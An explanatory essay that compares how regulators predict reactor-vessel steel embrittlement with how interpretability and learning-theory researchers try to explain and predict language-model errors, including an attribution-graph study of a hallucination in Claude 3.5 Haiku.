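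The NRC's *Regulatory Guidance on the Alternate Pressurized Thermal Shock Rule* (2018) sets out the alternative rule's stricter checks. The operator tests whether the measured shifts are too high on average, whether the gap between measurement and prediction widens as fluence rises, and whether any single result is an outlier. With three measurements on a weld like the one above, the average fails if it is more than about 36 °F above the prediction. But three measurements can hardly ever show a widening gap, because the slope of the trend would have to be 31.8 times its standard error, compared with 2.65 times for 15 measurements.

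The samples in the capsules are nearly the same metal as the vessel and sit in nearly the same conditions, so engineers need to extrapolate much less than they do for most steel structures. But the samples receive their neutrons faster than the vessel wall does. The Charpy test also measures energy rather than toughness, so engineers have to assume that the toughness curve moves by as much as the Charpy temperature. Neural network developers could do better in one respect, because software can be copied exactly. They could train a copy further than the model in use and see what goes wrong with it first.

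### Where the 1988 curve goes wrong

Engineers call the formula for the shift an embrittlement trend curve. The curve in 10 CFR 50.61, which also appears in a 1988 NRC guide, was fitted to 177 measurements. *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* (Rudland, Hiser and colleagues, 2022), a report by NRC staff, describes the causes of embrittlement as well understood but says that no quantitative physical model adequately connects them to toughness. The curve is reliable only where there were data to fit.

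A newer database holds 1,878 measurements from power reactors in 13 countries. The 1988 curve begins to underpredict the measured embrittlement at a fluence of about 3 × 10¹⁹ (f = 3), and the error becomes statistically significant at f = 6. The trend is clear for plates and forgings, but there are too few measurements on welds to draw a conclusion. The scatter is also larger than the 1988 guide allows for. About 19 percent of the measurements fall more than two standard deviations from the prediction, compared with the about 5 percent expected if the guide's standard deviation were right.

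The 1988 formula multiplies a single function of fluence by a chemistry factor, so its curve has the same shape for every steel and only the height differs. The function flattens as fluence rises, peaks at about f = 25, and then falls, which implies that further neutron exposure repairs the steel. Rudland and colleagues attribute this to a lack of high-fluence data and doubt that the formula's developers expected anyone to use it in that range. For a circumferential weld with the composition of the example, the formula reaches a maximum of about 286 °F, so it would never predict that the weld reaches its 300 °F limit.

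The formula in the alternative rule adds two terms instead. The copper term rises, then levels off as the available copper runs out. It is zero for steels with 0.072 percent copper or less. The term for the remaining damage keeps growing with the square root of fluence. The table compares the two formulas for the example weld and for a low-copper plate, both with 0.60 percent nickel. The newer formula's values are calculated with the average temperature, neutron flux, manganese and phosphorus in the data used to develop it.

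| Steel | Formula | Shift at f = 2 | Shift at f = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld, 0.25% copper | 1988 | 209 °F | 253 °F |
| Weld, 0.25% copper | Alternative rule | 195 °F | 232 °F |
| Plate, 0.05% copper | 1988 | 37 °F | 45 °F |
| Plate, 0.05% copper | Alternative rule | 51 °F | 88 °F |

The 1988 curve predicts a larger shift than the newer one for the weld, but only about half the newer value for the plate at f = 6. Because steel with little copper does not embrittle much, even the larger shift would normally leave the plate's reference temperature far below 270 °F. In this comparison, at least, the largest relative error occurs in a steel that is far from the limit.

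### What the error does to safety

Sixty percent of the pressurized-water reactors operating in the US in 2022 were on course to pass f = 3 within 80 years of operation, and 25 percent were on course to pass f = 6. Most were first licensed for 40 years, and the NRC has since approved some to run for 80.

Rudland and colleagues recalculated the reference temperatures of about 200 materials from 21 reactors with a better curve, which the standards body ASTM published in 2015. The curve uses seven variables and 32 fitted constants. Most of the reactors were older and had high fluence. The reference temperature of the most embrittled material, which decides whether a plant meets the limit, rose by up to about 60 °F in plates and forgings and 40 °F in welds. At fluences below f = 4, many welds had lower reference temperatures than before. In a fifth of the plants, a different material became the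 most embrittled.

They then estimated how often a pressurized thermal shock would drive a crack through the wall after 80 years of operation. The highest estimate for any reactor was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per year with the 2015 curve and 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ with the curve from the alternative rule. Both are more than ten times below the criterion of one in a million. The 1988 curve gave one reactor 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, less than a factor of three below the criterion. Each of the three curves put a different reactor closest to the limit, so the results support the conclusion that the plants in the sample are safe from this kind of accident, but they don't establish which plant is safest.

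The results for routine operation are less reassuring. Operators may not put a vessel under full pressure until it is warm enough, and the permitted combinations of pressure and temperature depend on the reference temperature. If the curve underpredicts embrittlement, the limits allow too much pressure in a vessel that is too cold. Simulations modeled a pressurized-water reactor cooling along the edge of its permitted range. With a crack a quarter of the way through the wall, the chance of the crack running all the way through passed one in a million when the curve's prediction was as little as 20 °F too low. For a shallow crack, the error had to reach 50 °F.

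Operators seldom follow that edge, and cracks of that kind are rare. When the staff simulated 42 actual cooldowns, the chance of failure was low in most of them. After accounting for how often such cooldowns and cracks should occur, they expected the yearly frequency of failure to generally stay below one in a million. They could not conclude this for every plant, because the uncertainties could change the result by several orders of magnitude. Where an operator had tested samples only at low fluence, the error might exceed 150 °F, and the frequency might then exceed the criterion.

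### Tests that operators put off

A capsule with a high fluence would show an operator whether the curve was wrong for that plant. But the standard that governs the capsules dates from 1982, when reactors were expected to run for 40 years. It lets an operator delay removing the last capsule and then keep it untested. Some operators have repeatedly postponed the same capsule, counting it first toward 40 years of operation, then 60, then 80. One reactor approved to run for 80 years had test results that covered only about the first 25 years.

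Early measurements can mislead operators about later embrittlement. Rudland and colleagues plotted measurements from three plants, and each followed its own trend. As fluence rose, the curve increasingly overpredicted embrittlement at one plant and increasingly underpredicted it at another. At the third, it always overpredicted. Nobody knows why the plants differ. The staff estimated that an operator who kept trusting the curve because early samples matched it could end up underestimating the shift by as much as 180 °F.

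Even a test at high fluence may not correct the number. The staff worked through a hypothetical plant whose late samples follow the newer trend. The 1988 procedure refits the height of the curve to the samples but keeps its shape, so the refitted curve still misses some of the late results by more than 56 °F. Under the guide, data with that much scatter are not credible, so the operator would discard the plant's own measurements and go back to the tabulated curve, which is further off. The credibility check can therefore exclude good measurements that show the formula is wrong.

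### Four years without a new curve

In March 2022 the NRC staff asked the Commission, the appointed officials who run the agency, for permission to change the rules. They proposed more testing for plants in long-term operation and a corrected fluence function only for high-fluence steel. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2025) shows votes in April 2024, April 2025 and July 2025. The Commission approved the plan on July 15, 2025, more than three years after the request.

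The approval came with conditions. Marzano (2025), in *Commissioner Marzano Vote Comments on SECY-22-0019*, argued against tying plants to a single calculation or model, and the Commission instructed the staff not to do so. It also asked them to explore whether AI could help analyze the existing data, as a supplement to future samples. A month earlier, the Commission had denied a petition about alternative calculations of embrittlement, as Safford (2025) records in *Staff Requirements*. According to the Federal Register, the petitioner had asked the NRC to allow the 2015 curve as an option in 10 CFR 50.61.

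In June 2026 the NRC staff published a paper on possible changes. Two weeks later, *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking* (Poehler, 2026) reported that the agency had no schedule for the new rule. In mid-July the regulation still contained the 1988 formula. The NRC has announced a meeting for November 17, 2026. *RPV Embrittlement and Surveillance for Long-Term Operation* (NRC, 2026) lists its topics, which include new trend curves and measuring toughness directly instead of inferring it from Charpy tests.

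### Why the number remained usable

Engineers have kept embrittlement under control for more than 35 years while relying on a flawed formula to predict it. The explicit margin explains only part of this. It is about 34 °F for a plate with a precisely measured initial value, while the newer curve raised predictions for some of the most embrittled plates and forgings by up to 60 °F. The margin also has to cover ordinary scatter, so it can't be counted on to absorb errors in the curve. In thermal shock, much of the remaining protection comes from other sources, including pessimistic assumptions about the cracks and the rarity of severe accidents.

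The samples made the error visible because each had a known fluence and a measured shift. The staff could see that the curve was drifting from the measurements and at what fluence the drift began. If the 1988 guide had given only a verdict of safe or unsafe, nobody could have traced the error to one function of fluence and proposed replacing only that function. The staff could also use the newer curves to estimate how much the error mattered before anyone had agreed on a replacement.

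The reference temperature is a less complete state variable than K. Vessels with the same value can be at different risk, which is why there are separate limits for axial and circumferential welds, and why the alternative rule includes inspections. The reference temperature also doesn't account for manufacturing defects, such as the flakes that hydrogen leaves in some forgings. Rudland and colleagues note that the NRC assessed several of these problems one at a time, but never in combination.

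Its law of change has needed more repair than any other part, and depends most on further measurement. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, put two capsules into working reactors in 2016 and 2018. The capsules hold 27 steels that had already spent years in other reactors, and about ten more years should bring them to fluences as high as f = 10. The staff expect the results after 2028.

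## A wrong answer traced through features and circuits

The NRC staff who examined embrittlement had a measured shift for every steel sample, but no physical model that could derive it from the atoms. By contrast, when a language model gives a wrong answer, interpretability researchers can list hundreds of parts of the model that contributed to it, but they have no number to compare with a limit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one such mistake in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI developer Anthropic released in October 2024.

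### The Karpathy error

The researchers asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks," a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Researchers call such a made-up statement a hallucination. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku apologized and replied that it could not confidently name one.

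Language models learn to continue text plausibly, which explains the choice of paper, since a deep learning researcher could plausibly have written a famous deep learning paper. Outside the chat format, Haiku also completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball, although it had no information about such a person. Fine-tuning normally prevents this kind of guess in conversation, and Haiku declined to answer when asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays. This leaves open why it didn't decline in Karpathy's case.

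Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusals to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so the model refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. A question about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers.

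In the Karpathy prompt, several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers think Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though Haiku had no reliable information about his papers. With the refusal suppressed, the model produced a plausible guess.

### How the researchers built the graph

Haiku, like most language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average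 about 235 are active at each token.

The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction wherever it differs from the original. They call these corrections error nodes. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, from the original model's run, and hold them fixed. The corrected imitation then produces exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and the input to each feature becomes a simple sum:

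input to a feature = sum of (activation of each source × weight of its connection)

The feature activates only if the sum of the contributions to it exceeds a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold for a "can't answer" feature is 2, the chat format contributes 5, and an unfamiliar name contributes 3. The sum is 8, so the feature activates. If the name is familiar, the 3 disappears and the known-answer features contribute −4. The sum is then 1, so the feature stays off.

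An attribution graph shows every source and connection, and can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behavior that the graph explains by about 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The researchers then label features by reading text that activates them, and sort similar features by hand into groups such as "Can't answer".

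### What the interventions confirmed

The graph describes the imitation, so its account of Haiku is a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing feature activations in Haiku itself, after settling on the labels and groups. When they raised the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model stopped refusing and named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical." In the Karpathy prompt, suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse.

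These results support a causal claim, which a correlation between familiar names and wrong answers alone would not. Lindsey and colleagues say their findings agree with earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features for known and unknown entities using a different kind of feature extraction.

However, activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal, and most interventions had to be much stronger than naturally occurring activations. The researchers conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

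### How much of the computation the graph covers

Without the corrections, the imitation is much less accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues ran it in place of an 18-layer research model, the two agreed on the most likely next token in about half the cases. The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong, as well as those it predicted with more than 80 percent confidence, which would have been easier to match. Barez and colleagues caution that this figure comes from one small model and short texts like those in the transcoder's training data. For Haiku, the largest transcoder has a reconstruction error of about 22 percent, relative to the size of the signal.

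Because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it also doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt." The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why the model looked there. Choosing where to look is the main function of the two-head circuit that completes "Mrs Dalloway." The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II likewise omits the step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct.

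*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a transcoder on a small logical model whose real computation was known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. Training usually favors keeping few features active, which encouraged this replacement. A graph built from a transcoder can therefore match a model's behavior and still misrepresent how the model produces it.

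Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are success cases. They write that using the method to search a model for dangerous reasoning and finding none would be only modest evidence in a safety case, because there is a significant chance that the method missed the problem.

### Why the graph does not predict the next error

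A graph of the Karpathy error explains why Haiku answered that question, but we can't use it to estimate how many of the next thousand questions about researchers Haiku will get wrong. The error nodes and attention patterns are specific to one prompt, so each new question needs a new graph, which is built after the model has answered. A similar circuit may operate on other names, as it does for Batkin and Batson, but finding prompts that share a circuit doesn't show how often the model fails.

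The known-answer features act something like a load in the circuit because they push against the refusal features. When the researchers raised the known-answer features step by step in the Batson prompt, the effect grew. It might be possible to measure that push and find the value at which the model starts to hallucinate.

Three of the prompts show that the push alone would not be enough to predict an error. The known-answer features were inactive for Batson, and Haiku refused. They were weakly active for Karpathy, and Haiku answered wrongly. They were more strongly active for Jordan, and Haiku answered correctly. The error occurred at the middle value, so no single limit separates safe values from dangerous ones. What Haiku knew about each person also mattered. In engineering terms, the familiarity of the name acts as a load and the model's knowledge as a resistance, but the study does not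 measure the two in a common unit.

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a usable number. It scores the coherence of an internal pathway that processes context, and reports a correlation of −0.863 between that score and hallucination rates, so lower coherence goes with more hallucination. To serve as a damage parameter, the score would also need a limit that holds for new models and new questions.

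The graph does better at showing its range of validity. Error nodes show where the imitation has broken down, much as a large yielded zone shows that K no longer applies. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph visibly explained little. But this check is possible only after the graph has been built, and it cannot detect shortcuts that match the model's output while misrepresenting its computation.

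The graph also provides no law for predicting change. It describes only one set of weights, so if further training weakened the link between familiar names and refusals, an old graph would not show it.

### Different runs find different features

A law of change would also need features that stay the same from one measurement to the next. Researchers usually extract features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to different features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than 50 percent of the features recur when researchers repeat the training with the same data and design. Common and clearly interpretable features recur more often than rare ones.

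If a true set of features exists, researchers can recover it reliably when its directions are nearly perpendicular. When many directions are close together, several different combinations can produce the same activations, and the data don't determine which is right. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces similar problems in older methods mostly to feature sets that contain far more directions than the space has dimensions. If networks store features in superposition, this problem is hard to avoid. Some researchers now fine-tune the language model together with the autoencoder to keep the directions further apart, which changes the model to make it easier to describe.

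Individual features can also be unreliable detectors. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that detects words starting with S but may stay off for "short," because a more specific feature for that word already includes part of its direction. An engineer who monitored the first feature would then miss the word, even though the network still represents its first letter.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, conclude that the evidence does not single out one set of such features as mechanisms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is one true set. In their view, researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose.

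That standard is reasonable for explaining the Karpathy error, where the interventions worked whether or not the features were unique. It is harder to accept for a safety limit. If two laboratories got different toughness values for the same steel because their instruments started from different random numbers, neither value would be much use. A number that summarizes a network must also be reproducible.

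*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 autoencoders trained from different random starts. The unstable features rarely reappeared, but the subspaces they spanned did. A subspace is everything that can be reached by combining several directions. For example, you can reach any point on a floor by moving north or south and then east or west. You can also reach any point by moving along the two diagonals instead. In the same way, two autoencoders can learn different features that span the same subspace.

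### The level between atoms and beams

Fracture mechanics uses quantities at a scale between single grains and whole beams. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that most successful descriptions of materials also work at an intermediate scale. In *The Tyranny of Scales* (2013), he criticizes the assumption that one must either build a theory up from atoms or ignore small structure altogether. A steel beam that looks uniform to the eye contains microscopic grains, boundaries and inclusions, which determine its behavior far more directly than its atoms do.

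One of his historical examples concerns the equations for elastic solids. In the 1820s Claude-Louis Navier derived them from assumed forces between molecules and obtained a single elastic constant for solids that behave the same in every direction, but such solids need two. The molecular theory implied that Poisson's ratio is exactly 0.25 for all of them, but it is about 0.3 for steel and nearly 0.5 for rubber. George Green obtained two constants by reasoning about energy in a continuous material, without assuming anything about molecules.

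In *A Middle Way* (2021), Batterman argues that scientists should account for the small scale by studying a representative volume, a piece of material large enough to contain the typical structure but small compared with the whole object. Simple averages are not enough, because a material's behavior also depends on how its ingredients are arranged, which is visible only at this intermediate scale. For example, a layered block with equal amounts of a stiff material (100 gigapascals) and a soft one (1 gigapascal) has a stiffness of 50.5 gigapascals when pulled along the layers and about 2 when pulled across them.

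In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Benjamin Machta, James Sethna and colleagues explained mathematically why so much detail can drop out. They used Fisher information, which measures how much the probabilities of different observations change when a parameter changes. The larger the change, the more precisely observations can determine the parameter. They applied this measure to a model of diffusing particles and to the Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet. When they observed these systems at the finest scale, all the parameters mattered to a similar degree, but at larger scales the observations depended almost entirely on a few combinations of parameters.

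A random walk shows the effect. One walker steps one pace left or right with equal chances. Another stays put three times out of four, and otherwise jumps two paces left or right, also with equal chances. After one step, an observer can easily tell them apart. After 100 steps, each has about a 3.5 percent chance of being more than 20 paces from the start, because the result of many steps depends almost entirely on the average and spread of a single step, which are the same for both walkers.

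Machta and colleagues found similar compression in models from other sciences, including some with no obvious separation between large and small scales. This is encouraging for summarizing neural networks, which have billions of weights and no natural length scale. Researchers in learning mechanics hope for similar compression when they try to predict a network's average error from a few quantities.

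But whether a few numbers are enough depends on what one wants to predict. The details of individual steps drop out of the random walk because the steps are independent and their effects add up. In the Karpathy case the name mattered, and changing it to Batson reversed the outcome. A few numbers might still predict how often a model hallucinates over ten thousand questions.

### Candidates for the missing level

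Interpretability has no established level of description between individual circuits and a list of observed behaviors. Voss and colleagues pointed out this gap in *Branch Specialization* (2021), part of a series of articles on circuits in image-recognition networks. They compared their field to anatomy that had mostly studied "tiny little veins" and asked whether networks also have larger parts, comparable to a heart or a respiratory system.

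Their own candidate came from networks whose layers split into parallel branches, where related features tend to be in the same branch. In one layer of the image network InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related features were in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 10²⁰. In AlexNet, an earlier image network, one branch specialized in color and the other in black and white, and the same split appeared when the researchers retrained the network or used different pictures. They also found signs of specialization in layers without branches. Chris Olah, who first observed the phenomenon, extended the comparison in a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, to the distinctive patterns of weights in later layers, which might be studied as biologists study tissue.

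Unlike many autoencoder features, these structures recur across training runs. But they don't yet help predict failure, because knowing that a network has a color region doesn't give us a quantity that rises as the network approaches an error.

Population geometry might provide one. Researchers record the activity of many units for many inputs, treat each input as a point in space, and study the shape of the resulting cloud rather than labeling single features. Hu and colleagues cite evidence from the brain that this can reveal information not apparent in individual units. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists can still decode information about a task from the population after excluding the neurons that individually respond to that information.

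For hallucination, the relevant shapes might be two clouds, one of questions that the model can answer and one of questions that it can't. Suppose their centers are 6 units apart, and a cutoff halfway between them decides whether the model answers. If each cloud has a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 1.5 along the line between the centers, the cutoff is 2 standard deviations from each center, and the model answers about 2.3 percent of the unanswerable questions. If the standard deviation doubles to 3, the share rises to about 16 percent. The ratio of separation to spread would then be a single number that predicts the failure rate, but an experimenter would have to establish that the clouds are bell-shaped and that the model uses the cutoff.

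In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues proposed another candidate, a "global workspace" of verbalizable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. The term comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness, in which a small amount of information is available to many separate mental processes at once. A workspace shared by many circuits would be at the right scale for an intermediate description, but it would be less useful for the Karpathy error if a familiar name can suppress a refusal without entering the workspace. Persona directions, which track traits of a model's character, are a simpler candidate, with one projection for each trait.

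Hu and colleagues recommend treating the level of description as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a circuit should test whether a description of the whole population of units predicts the behavior better, and one who finds a population pattern should test whether a few units would be enough. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while its components changed. If that holds widely, the algorithm is a better unit of analysis than the components.

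### Should research start from the top?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large networks are complex systems that probably cannot be reduced to mechanisms short enough for a person to understand. They recommend starting with patterns across the whole system and working down from there. On this view, circuit research, including the Karpathy graph, starts in the wrong place by trying to take the network apart.

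Williams and colleagues reject the accusation that mechanistic research is reductionist. They argue that a mechanism can exist at any level, so an explanation in terms of organs is as mechanistic as one in terms of cells. This answers the philosophical objection, but a practical one remains because the tools behind the Karpathy graph produce descriptions at the finest level, and researchers still assemble the larger parts by hand.

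Lindsey and colleagues make a stronger defense. Top-down methods test ideas that someone already has. A simple classifier trained on the activations could check whether familiar names suppress refusals, but only once a researcher suspects that they do. The team wanted a method that made few assumptions and could surprise them, and they report that it did. They also describe top-down methods as complementary, so the disagreement is partly about where to put the effort.

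Defenders of the bottom-up approach can also point to biology, the science to which Lindsey and colleagues compare their work. Biologists make good predictions without an equation for an organism comparable to the equation for a beam. If two parents each carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene, each of their children has a one in four chance of having the disease. The mechanism runs from a changed protein to misshapen blood cells.

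The argument is sound but incomplete. The one-in-four figure comes from a rule about how genes pass to children, and Gregor Mendel inferred rules of that kind by counting peas. Much of medicine's ability to predict failure comes from similar counting. Knowledge of mechanisms helped explain why cholesterol matters, but doctors estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, using rates observed by following large groups of people.

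Researchers could do the same with the hallucination circuit. They could measure its known-answer and refusal features over thousands of questions with checkable answers, fit the rate of false answers as a function of those measurements, set a limit from the fit, and then test it on new questions and new models. Such a study might fail, for example because the features change from one training run to the next, but it would give the bottom-up approach a prediction that others could test.

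### Many ways to fail

Even if the study succeeded, it would cover only one kind of failure. Networks also follow harmful instructions, make arithmetic mistakes and repeat themselves endlessly, and these failures may have little in common inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms operating in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated, so hallucination alone may have more than one cause. The objection is that steel has a damage parameter because every brittle fracture starts at a crack, and networks have no equivalent.

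Fracture is less uniform than this objection assumes. The K of the earlier examples describes a crack whose faces pull apart, which engineers call mode I. The faces can also slide over each other in the direction of the crack's advance (mode II), or sideways, as when someone tears a sheet of paper (mode III). Each mode has its own stress intensity factor, and engineers combine them through the energy that the crack releases. For a thin sheet of stiffness E and Poisson's ratio ν, the energy per unit of new crack area, if the crack grows straight ahead, is

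G = (K₁² + K₂² + (1 + ν)K₃²)/E

A crack with K₁ = 30 and K₂ = 20 MPa√m therefore releases as much energy as a mode I crack with K₁ of about 36. Engineers still have to measure how much energy the material absorbs under different mixtures of modes, partly because a crack loaded in sliding tends to turn. They also check steel structures for yielding, buckling and corrosion, using a different quantity for each. A network might similarly need separate numbers for hallucination, harmful compliance and loss of the ability to learn.

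The reply shows that demanding one universal number is too strict, but it doesn't show that each kind of network failure has its own number. The three modes are also a complete set, because the symmetry of the elastic field near a crack tip allows no others. An engineer who has calculated all three has accounted for every way a load can act on the tip. Researchers have no comparable argument for networks, and the list of known failures is still growing.

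## Predicting test error from a few quantities

Researchers can predict one broad measure of a network's performance surprisingly well, even though nobody has a complete list of the ways a network can fail. For a language model, that measure is the test loss. To compute it, researchers run the model on text it did not see in training, take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. At a probability of one quarter, the loss is about 1.39.

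### Scaling laws

Within a family of similarly designed networks, three numbers largely determine the final test loss: the amount of computation spent on training, the amount of data, and the number of weights. The loss falls as a power of each, and researchers call these relationships scaling laws. For computation, the law has the form

loss = A × (computation)^(−b)

where A and b come from fitting the losses of networks that somebody has already trained. With an invented exponent of b = 0.05, doubling the computation lowers the loss by about 3.4 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

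Scaling laws, like Paris's law for crack growth, are power laws whose constants must be fitted, and this is the main weakness of both. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws. Many researchers suspect that the exponents reflect structure in the data, but they may also depend on the network's design and the training method. Developers can use a fitted law to decide how to allocate computation, but a different kind of network or data needs a new fit, much as a different steel needs a new toughness test.

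### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues regard scaling laws as one sign that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They call this theory learning mechanics, because it would describe how weights move during training much as mechanics describes how objects move under forces. They want it to predict averages and other broad statistics instead of following each weight, and to make numerical predictions that experiments can contradict.

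They base their case on five bodies of work. In one, theorists study networks simple enough that the equations for training can be solved exactly. A deep linear network, which leaves out the nonlinear functions between layers, learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. Ordinary networks often do something similar.

Some theorists let a quantity such as the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity, much as physicists derive pV = nRT for infinitely many molecules and apply it to a real tank. Depending on how the starting weights are scaled, a very wide network can be "lazy" or "rich." In a lazy network each weight barely changes during training, and theorists can predict the test error accurately from the network's design and the structure of the data. But a lazy network learns no new features, so the theory often overestimates how much data a real network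 needs. A rich network learns features but is harder to analyze. Simon and colleagues compare the lazy network to a material that springs back under a small force, and the rich network to one that yields under a larger force.

The search for simple empirical laws, including scaling laws, and the study of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, are separate bodies of work. One hyperparameter is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, so a value found on a small network is wrong for a large one. A different convention, called maximal update parameterization, keeps the best value nearly constant. Developers can then tune a small network and use the same settings on a large one. This is a form of similitude, but it transfers training settings rather than a failure limit.

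The last group of papers describes behavior that very different networks share. For example, two image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

Simon and colleagues propose studying networks at three levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics would be the physics, interpretability (the study of features and circuits) the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals the psychology. They concede that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. For instance, nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats using pixel values. They hope learning mechanics can give interpretability firmer foundations, for example by explaining when a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations.

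Their title is a forecast, and the evidence for it is uneven. They acknowledge that most large-scale statistics of a network follow no simple law, or don't appear to until plotted against the right quantity, and that the systems theorists understand are much simpler than a large language model. They reply that partial theories, such as the one for hyperparameters, already help.

### A limit that networks reach without breaking

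One of the empirical laws they describe resembles the relation between a load and a limit. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. Training moves the network downhill. Sharpness is the curvature of the landscape at the network's current position, usually measured in the direction where it curves most.

In a parabolic valley with curvature s and a learning rate η, each training step multiplies the signed distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.01 and s = 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends closer to it. With s = 250, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots and ends farther away. The steps diverge when s exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here.

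When a typical network trains on its whole dataset at every step, its sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. Theory gives this limit without any fitted constant and in the same units as the measured sharpness. Fracture mechanics cannot do this for toughness. But reaching the limit doesn't make the network fail, because the weights start to oscillate and move toward flatter regions of the loss, which lowers the sharpness again. The limit also concerns the stability of training rather than error on new data.

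### When a few numbers determine their own future

A scaling law predicts the loss at the end of training, whereas a law of change would have to predict the course of training from a few quantities measured at one moment. In *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when this is possible without approximation. Under this condition, which they call exact closure, the rate of change of each quantity in the set depends only on the current values of the quantities in the set, so their future values can be calculated without looking at the weights.

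Their smallest example is a network with two weights, a and w, and an output u = a × w that training pushes toward 2. Suppose one network has weights of 1 and 1, and another has weights of 2 and ½. Both output 1. But the output changes at a rate proportional to a² + w², which is 2 for the first network and 4.25 for the second, so the second starts out learning more than twice as fast. The output alone is therefore not a sufficient state variable. Adding the quantity g = a² + w² fixes this:

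du/dt = −g(u − 2)

dg/dt = −4u(u − 2)

The right-hand sides contain only u and g, so the equations for these two quantities are closed. They don't reduce the number of variables, though, because u and g replace only two weights.

Wang and colleagues' larger example does reduce the number of quantities to track, from 720 weights to 15 averages. The network has 240 neurons with three weights each. The neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so each neuron is either on or off for a given input. They trained the network on three inputs and sorted the neurons into three groups by which inputs switched them on. For each group they kept five averages, such as the average product of a neuron's input weight and output weight. They proved that these 15 averages form a closed system, and solving its 15 equations gave the same outputs as simulating all 720 weights, to within about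 10⁻¹³. A standard approximation, which assumes that the network responds to training throughout as it did at the start, drifted away from the true outputs.

The five equations for each group are the same for networks of any width. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 60 to 1,920 neurons from random starting weights. The differences from the ideal infinitely wide network shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width about halved them.

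The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer and ReLU or a similar function, trained in very small steps on all their data at once. It holds only while no neuron switches on or off for any training input. This condition is easy to check during a run, as an engineer checks the size of the yielded zone. But once a neuron switches, it belongs to a different group, and correcting the averages requires its individual weights, which the 15 numbers do not include. Wang and colleagues do not claim that five averages per group are enough in general for smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which many language models use. The summary is also smaller than the full set of weights only if neurons share groups, because with one neuron per group it would have five numbers for every three weights.

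The 15 numbers also determine the network's outputs only on the three training inputs. A summary that reproduces the output for every possible input needs at least two numbers per neuron, provided the neurons all switch at different points. For this network, that is at least 480 numbers, compared with 720 weights. Wang and colleagues derive this minimum from a general rule that a summary must contain at least as many numbers as there are outputs that can vary independently.

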